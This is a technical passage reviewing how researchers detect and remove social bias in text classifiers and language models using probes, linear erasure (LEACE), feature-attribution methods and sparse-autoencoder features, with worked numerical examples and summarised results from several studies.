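A probe that recovers gender shows that the information is present, but the classifier may not use it. Suppose a classifier adds the activations of the first 50 of the 100 units and subtracts those of the other 50. The group difference of 0.2 per unit adds 10 to the total and subtracts 10, so the classifier's output does not depend on the group. A probe on the same units would still identify gender correctly 84% of the time.

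Something like this may have happened with the tweets, which Elazar and Goldberg had balanced so that race alone was useless for predicting sentiment. A probe still identified the writer's race correctly in 64.5% of cases. Similarly, De-Arteaga and colleagues found occupations for which the network gave weight to the word "women" but identified the occupation about equally well for men and women.

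To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. Removal did the most harm in layer 11, but earlier studies had found that probes work best in earlier layers, so a developer who relied on probes would have looked in the wrong place.

Removing a bias clumsily also destroys other information. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the erasure method LEACE, but to 3.24 with a cruder method. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Someone using only the cruder method would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

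### How far linear methods can go

The same experiment supports a more hopeful view. LEACE removes only information that a linear predictor could use, and removing it made the model perform far worse, so the model must have relied heavily on information in linear form. Belrose and colleagues cite other research in which networks store many concepts as directions. If social biases are usually stored this way, developers can find much of a bias by comparing group averages, even when it is spread across many units.

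The last step of most classifiers is linear, a weighted sum of the final activations. As Ravfogel and colleagues argue, that step cannot use information that only a nonlinear classifier could extract. A small network's 85.0% success on edited word vectors therefore matters much less if the next step is a weighted sum than if another network will process the vectors. However, LEACE's rebound on the biographies shows that a linear last step can still find differences within an occupation after the overall difference is gone.

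Attempts to measure bias directly from such directions have had mixed results. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, derived directions for concepts like "doctor", "male" and "female" from a language model's activations, with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. Their bias score is the difference between two cosines:

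| cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female) |.

The abstract reports a correlation above 0.85 with standard tests of bias, but the full results are much less consistent. Correlations with four tests of behaviour ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 for the model Gemma 2 9B and from −0.94 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. A ranking of six items could produce these values, so each correlation probably rests on only six comparisons.

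Linear erasure in a toxicity classifier is also different from correcting the raters' mistakes. If a developer used LEACE to erase dialect from the final activations, the average score before conversion to a probability would become the same for posts in African American English (AAE) and in mainstream English. This would be right if the two sets of posts were equally toxic, but the developer cannot establish that from the labels. Even then, the edit could equalise the averages by lowering the scores of truly abusive AAE posts while leaving a friendly greeting in AAE above the threshold. The developer would also need examples labelled by dialect to fit the edit.

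## What attribution and sparse features can locate

Most erasure methods need examples labelled by group, so a developer can use them only against a bias somebody has already thought of. Two other kinds of method start from how the classifier processes a text. Feature attribution scores each word by its contribution to the output. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into features that people can interpret, so a developer can switch off those that shouldn't affect the output.

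### Attribution on one sentence

Suppose a classifier flags "My gay friend hates queueing" as toxic, and only "gay" and "hates" affect its output. With both words blanked out, the log-odds of "toxic" are −4, a probability of 2%. "Hates" alone raises the probability to 5%, "gay" alone to 12%, and the two together to 73%. If g and h are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, then

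log-odds = −4 + 2g + h + 2gh.

The last term is an interaction, an extra effect when the two words appear together.

Occlusion removes one word and measures how much the output changes. Removing "gay" lowers the log-odds from 1 to −3, so the word scores 4. Gradient methods use the slope of the output as the input changes. Here the slope for g is 2 + 2h, which is also 4 when h = 1. In a real network each word is a list of numbers, each with its own slope, so the developer has to combine these slopes into one score for the word.

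LIME makes copies of the sentence with random words deleted and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If each deletion halves a copy's weight, "gay" scores (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 3.3.

SHAP adds the words in every order and averages what each one contributes. "Gay" contributes 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after "hates", so it scores 3. Integrated gradients gradually moves all the words from blank to full strength and averages the slopes along the way, which also gives 3.

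| Method | "gay" | "hates" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, gradient | 4 | 3 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SHAP, integrated gradients | 3 | 2 |

The SHAP scores add up to 5, the difference between the classifier's scores for the sentence and its blank version. The occlusion scores add up to 7 because each includes the full interaction between the words. The occlusion score of 4 for "gay" shows how much the classifier's score would change without that word.

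These scores would all be the same whether the classifier learned to react to "gay" from raters' mistakes or from an unbalanced sample of comments. Influence functions can at least trace a prediction to particular training examples, while attribution only identifies words in the input.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used attribution to find and reduce over-reliance on identity terms. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, then ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles containing words such as "muslim" and "black". They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. BERT flagged 22% of the articles as hate speech.

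Their attribution method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), measures a word's effect apart from its neighbours. It replaces the nearby words with others that a language model suggests, and averages the change in the score s when the word is masked:

φ(word) = average of [s(text) − s(text without the word)].

In the sentence about queueing, most replacements for "hates" would be neutral, so "gay" would score about 2. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss,

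α · Σ φ(w)²,

where the sum runs over the identity words in the text. In the example, pushing φ to zero removes the term 2g but leaves 2gh. The probability of "toxic" falls from 73% to 27%, and the classifier can still react to "gay" in hostile company. A penalty on ordinary occlusion scores would suppress the interaction too.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1 combines the share of hate speech found with the share of flags that are correct.

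| Training | Hate speech found | F1 | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Identity words removed | 60.1% | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Occlusion penalty | 69.7% | 64.1 | 10.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 9.9% |

Removing the words reduced false alarms about as much as the stronger SOC penalty did, but the classifier missed more hate speech. BERT raised fewer false alarms to begin with when it was trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. It flagged 7.7% of the articles with ordinary training and 4.6% with the stronger penalty.

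After SOC training on the Gab posts, "poisoned" and "blamed" were among the 20 most influential words, which makes sense for a detector of dehumanising language. But "stayed" and "ought" were also among them, so the training may have replaced some accidental clues with others.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on hate speech classifiers. It compared the scores each method gave to identity terms with how much the classifier's output changed when those terms were swapped. In one test, the language model Qwen3-4B classified 4,000 comments that mentioned race. Swapping the terms changed its output by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the half of the comments where the identity term had higher gradient scores, and by 0.1 points in the other half. When asked which of its predictions relied on bias, Qwen3-4B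 flagged 86, and swapping the terms affected those less than the rest.

Attribution was a poor guide to which of several models was fairest. No attribution method consistently did as well as running the swap test on a few hundred other examples, and the swap test usually takes less computing. Penalising attribution scores in training worked better, consistently narrowing the gaps between groups in missed hate speech. But attribution needed a list of identity terms here, and a developer who has that list can usually run the swap test and measure the effect directly.

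### Questions that attribution cannot answer

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, which means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a chosen baseline. They are also linear, so if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with these properties can fail to reveal how a model responds to a change in its input.

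Two hypothetical classifiers take only one input, the estimated probability that a post is in African American English (AAE). For this post the probability is 0.5, and the baseline is 0.

| Probability of AAE | Classifier A's score | Classifier B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With a single input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. This difference is 0.3 for A and zero for B, so dialect seems to matter only to A, but for posts close to this one it matters only to B.

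The theorem covers anyone who uses such attributions to decide whether a model depends on a feature near a given example. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a model that does depend on it, and specificity the chance of recognising one that does not, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which tossing a coin would also achieve. The proof constructs pairs of models like A and B. A flexible model can behave in any way near the example and still receive any attribution, because its behaviour elsewhere can make up the difference.

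The theorem concerns features that vary over a range, but the same problem can arise with words, which are either present or absent. Suppose "gay" lowered the log-odds by 2 on its own and raised them by 2 next to "hates". In a sentence with both words, the SHAP score of "gay" would be zero, although removing it would lower the log-odds by 2.

The proof covers a worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at detecting whether a network was sensitive to a feature. Plain gradients and LIME did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

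Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, so their results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues. Their theorem also doesn't apply to the methods that did best on hate speech, occlusion and the size of the gradient, because those methods are not complete. They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on changed inputs, which for an identity term again means swapping it.

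### How a sparse autoencoder works

Attribution to words can't separate two uses of the same word, or show what the network has computed from several words together. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for that information in the activations. Building one takes five steps.

1. Run a large amount of ordinary text through the network and record the activations x at one layer.
2. Multiply each x by a table of adjustable numbers to get a much longer list of features, and set negative values to zero. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, 512 activations become 32,768 features.
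3. Rebuild the activations by giving each feature i a direction vᵢ and adding up the directions in proportion to the feature values fᵢ.
4. Adjust all the numbers to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where x̂ is the rebuilt version.
5. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and give the feature a name.

The first part of the loss rewards rebuilding the activations accurately, and the second rewards using few features. The two-unit network described earlier, which stores insult, religion and sexuality as arrows 120 degrees apart, shows why the second part matters. A text with an insult and a mention of religion produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). Adding one insult arrow and one religion arrow rebuilds them exactly. Adding two insult arrows, two religion arrows and one sexuality arrow gives the same result, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The penalty is 2λ for the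 first combination and 5λ for the second, so training favours the one that matches the text.

The autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts to look for. However, the feature names in step 5 are human or machine guesses, and they depend on the text examined. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature with the published description "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

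### Switching off gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to correct a classifier without any examples in which the misleading clue failed to predict the right answer. They took only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, the collection of short biographies, and trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell the professions apart. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so a classifier could fit the training data equally well by using gender or profession.

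Their procedure, SHIFT, first estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero. Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the researchers used integrated gradients, an attribution method, and checked the estimates against the effects of actually changing features. This step left 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biographies.

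The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. It should be close to 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
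| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison favored the neurons because the researchers chose them using gender labels from the balanced set. They had planned to choose neurons by interpreting them, as they did with features, but could interpret almost none. SHIFT still did better without those labels, which is good evidence that features are more useful than neurons for this task.

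Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a gender clue they had planted themselves, so they knew what an irrelevant feature would look like. The test therefore doesn't establish that SHIFT can remove clues nobody knows about in advance, which is how they present it. The bias also came entirely from which biographies they selected, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistaken raters.

### Larger models and different autoencoders

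*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the task on Pythia-70M and two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, finds important features by fitting a regression that predicts the label from the features and sets most weights to zero. A person still decides which selected features concern gender. The table gives profession accuracy on balanced data, with worst-group accuracy in brackets.

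| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% (24.4%) | 69.6% (4.1%) | 70.8% (23.4%) |
| SHIFT | 88.5% (76.0%) | 72.8% (43.7%) | 77.1% (67.9%) |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% (75.8%) | 77.5% (50.5%) | 81.5% (69.8%) |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% (89.0%) | 94.2% (92.4%) | 96.0% (90.3%) |
| CircuitLasso and retraining | 94.2% (88.7%) | 95.1% (92.9%) | 96.9% (91.5%) |
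| Probe on a few features | 84.0% (70.0%) | 90.5% (87.5%) | 95.0% (91.0%) |

On Pythia-70M, most of SHIFT's improvement came from switching features off, whereas on the Gemma models most of it came from retraining. Switching features off in the Gemma models did bring gender accuracy close to 50%, so the remaining errors probably came from damage to the information about profession. On the largest model, a simple probe limited to a few sparse features came within two percentage points of the best method.

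CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908. Neither figure includes the time a person spends reading the features, which numbered 59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT.

A general autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that is rare in its training text. To address this, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started from five biographies, retrieved similar passages from a large text collection, and trained existing autoencoders further on those passages. This raised SHIFT's accuracy for the worst group on the professor and nurse task from 76.0% to 88.5%. When the classifier was also retrained, accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.5%.

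Part of the larger gain may come from how the researchers chose which features to switch off. They used a program that relied on labels from the balanced set, whereas the figures for the general autoencoder are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. A second comparison gives clearer support. When the researchers kept only an eighth of the general autoencoder's features, accuracy for the worst group was 48.6%, and further training on the retrieved passages raised it to 78.8%.

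Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points also learn different features. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how closely each feature of a large autoencoder matched its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine was between 0.20 and 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. When they combined eight smaller autoencoders, each trained on what the previous ones had not reconstructed, the average rose to between 0.58 and 0.71.

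They then tested an automated version of SHIFT, in which a program uses gender labels to choose 20 features to switch off. The score is

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before).

For professors and nurses, the ensemble closed 6.6% of the gap and a single large autoencoder closed 4.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The original SHIFT closed about 86% by the same formula, before retraining. The comparison is rough because Marks and colleagues switched off 55 features throughout the network, while Gadgil and colleagues switched off 20 in one layer. Still, it suggests that improving the autoencoder matters less than how many features are removed and who chooses them.

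### What the features leave out

An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. The autoencoders in the work of Marks and colleagues missed 1% to 15% of the variance, and nobody can interpret what they missed. A bias can matter even if it accounts for that little variance. In the network with a hundred weak signals, the difference between the groups is enough to identify the group 84% of the time, but it accounts for only about 1% of the units' variance, so an autoencoder could miss all of it.

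Features also do not match concepts one to one. The concept of women, for example, can split into several narrow features, such as one for female nurses and another for wives. A general feature can also fail to activate where a narrower one does, which researchers call absorption. A developer who switched off the general feature for women would then leave part of the association in place. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce both problems.

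Other features combine concepts that a developer would want to keep separate. Ahsan and Wallace looked in two Gemma 2 models for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they turned the feature up, the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up the corresponding features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The models' written explanations never mentioned race as a reason. Turning up the feature for Black patients may also have suggested incarceration, so the increase can't all be attributed to race.

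Switching the feature off worked well on a simple task. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. A warning against stereotypes in the prompt lowered the share to 64%, and switching the feature off lowered it to 46%. On more realistic tasks with patient notes, Ahsan and Wallace found that switching the feature off did not reliably reduce bias.

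A person also has to decide which features are relevant, and that judgement can be biased too. Most people would agree that gender doesn't make someone a professor, but it is harder to decide whether a feature for a friendly greeting in AAE belongs in a toxicity classifier. Someone who shares the raters' mistake would take the feature for a sign of abuse and keep it in the classifier. Language models can help describe features. In a test for *C²R*, GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about when a feature would be active, but knowing when a feature is active doesn't settle whether it should affect the score.

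### Looking for a bias nobody suspected

None of these studies used sparse features to discover an unsuspected label bias. The experiments on biographies used a known gender bias and correct labels. Ahsan and Wallace were already looking for race. The associations they found were in the language model, and there is no sign that annotators' labels caused them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which applies sparse autoencoders to seven datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers. The method looks for features that predict which answer people preferred, without starting from a list of suspected biases. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts, such as whether an answer has several paragraphs with headings, accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. *Automated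 Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* extends the search to language models that judge answers.

These methods can show what raters reward, but not whether the raters are right. Raters might prefer answers with headings because those answers are clearer, or because they are reading hastily. A developer would still need trusted labels to establish label bias, but could use the features to help decide which texts to have relabelled. If raters had marked every post with the friendly greeting as toxic, a feature for the greeting would strongly predict their labels, and the developer could send the posts that activate it to AAE speakers for relabelling. This would work only if the autoencoder had learned such a feature, which is less likely if the greeting was rare in its training text.
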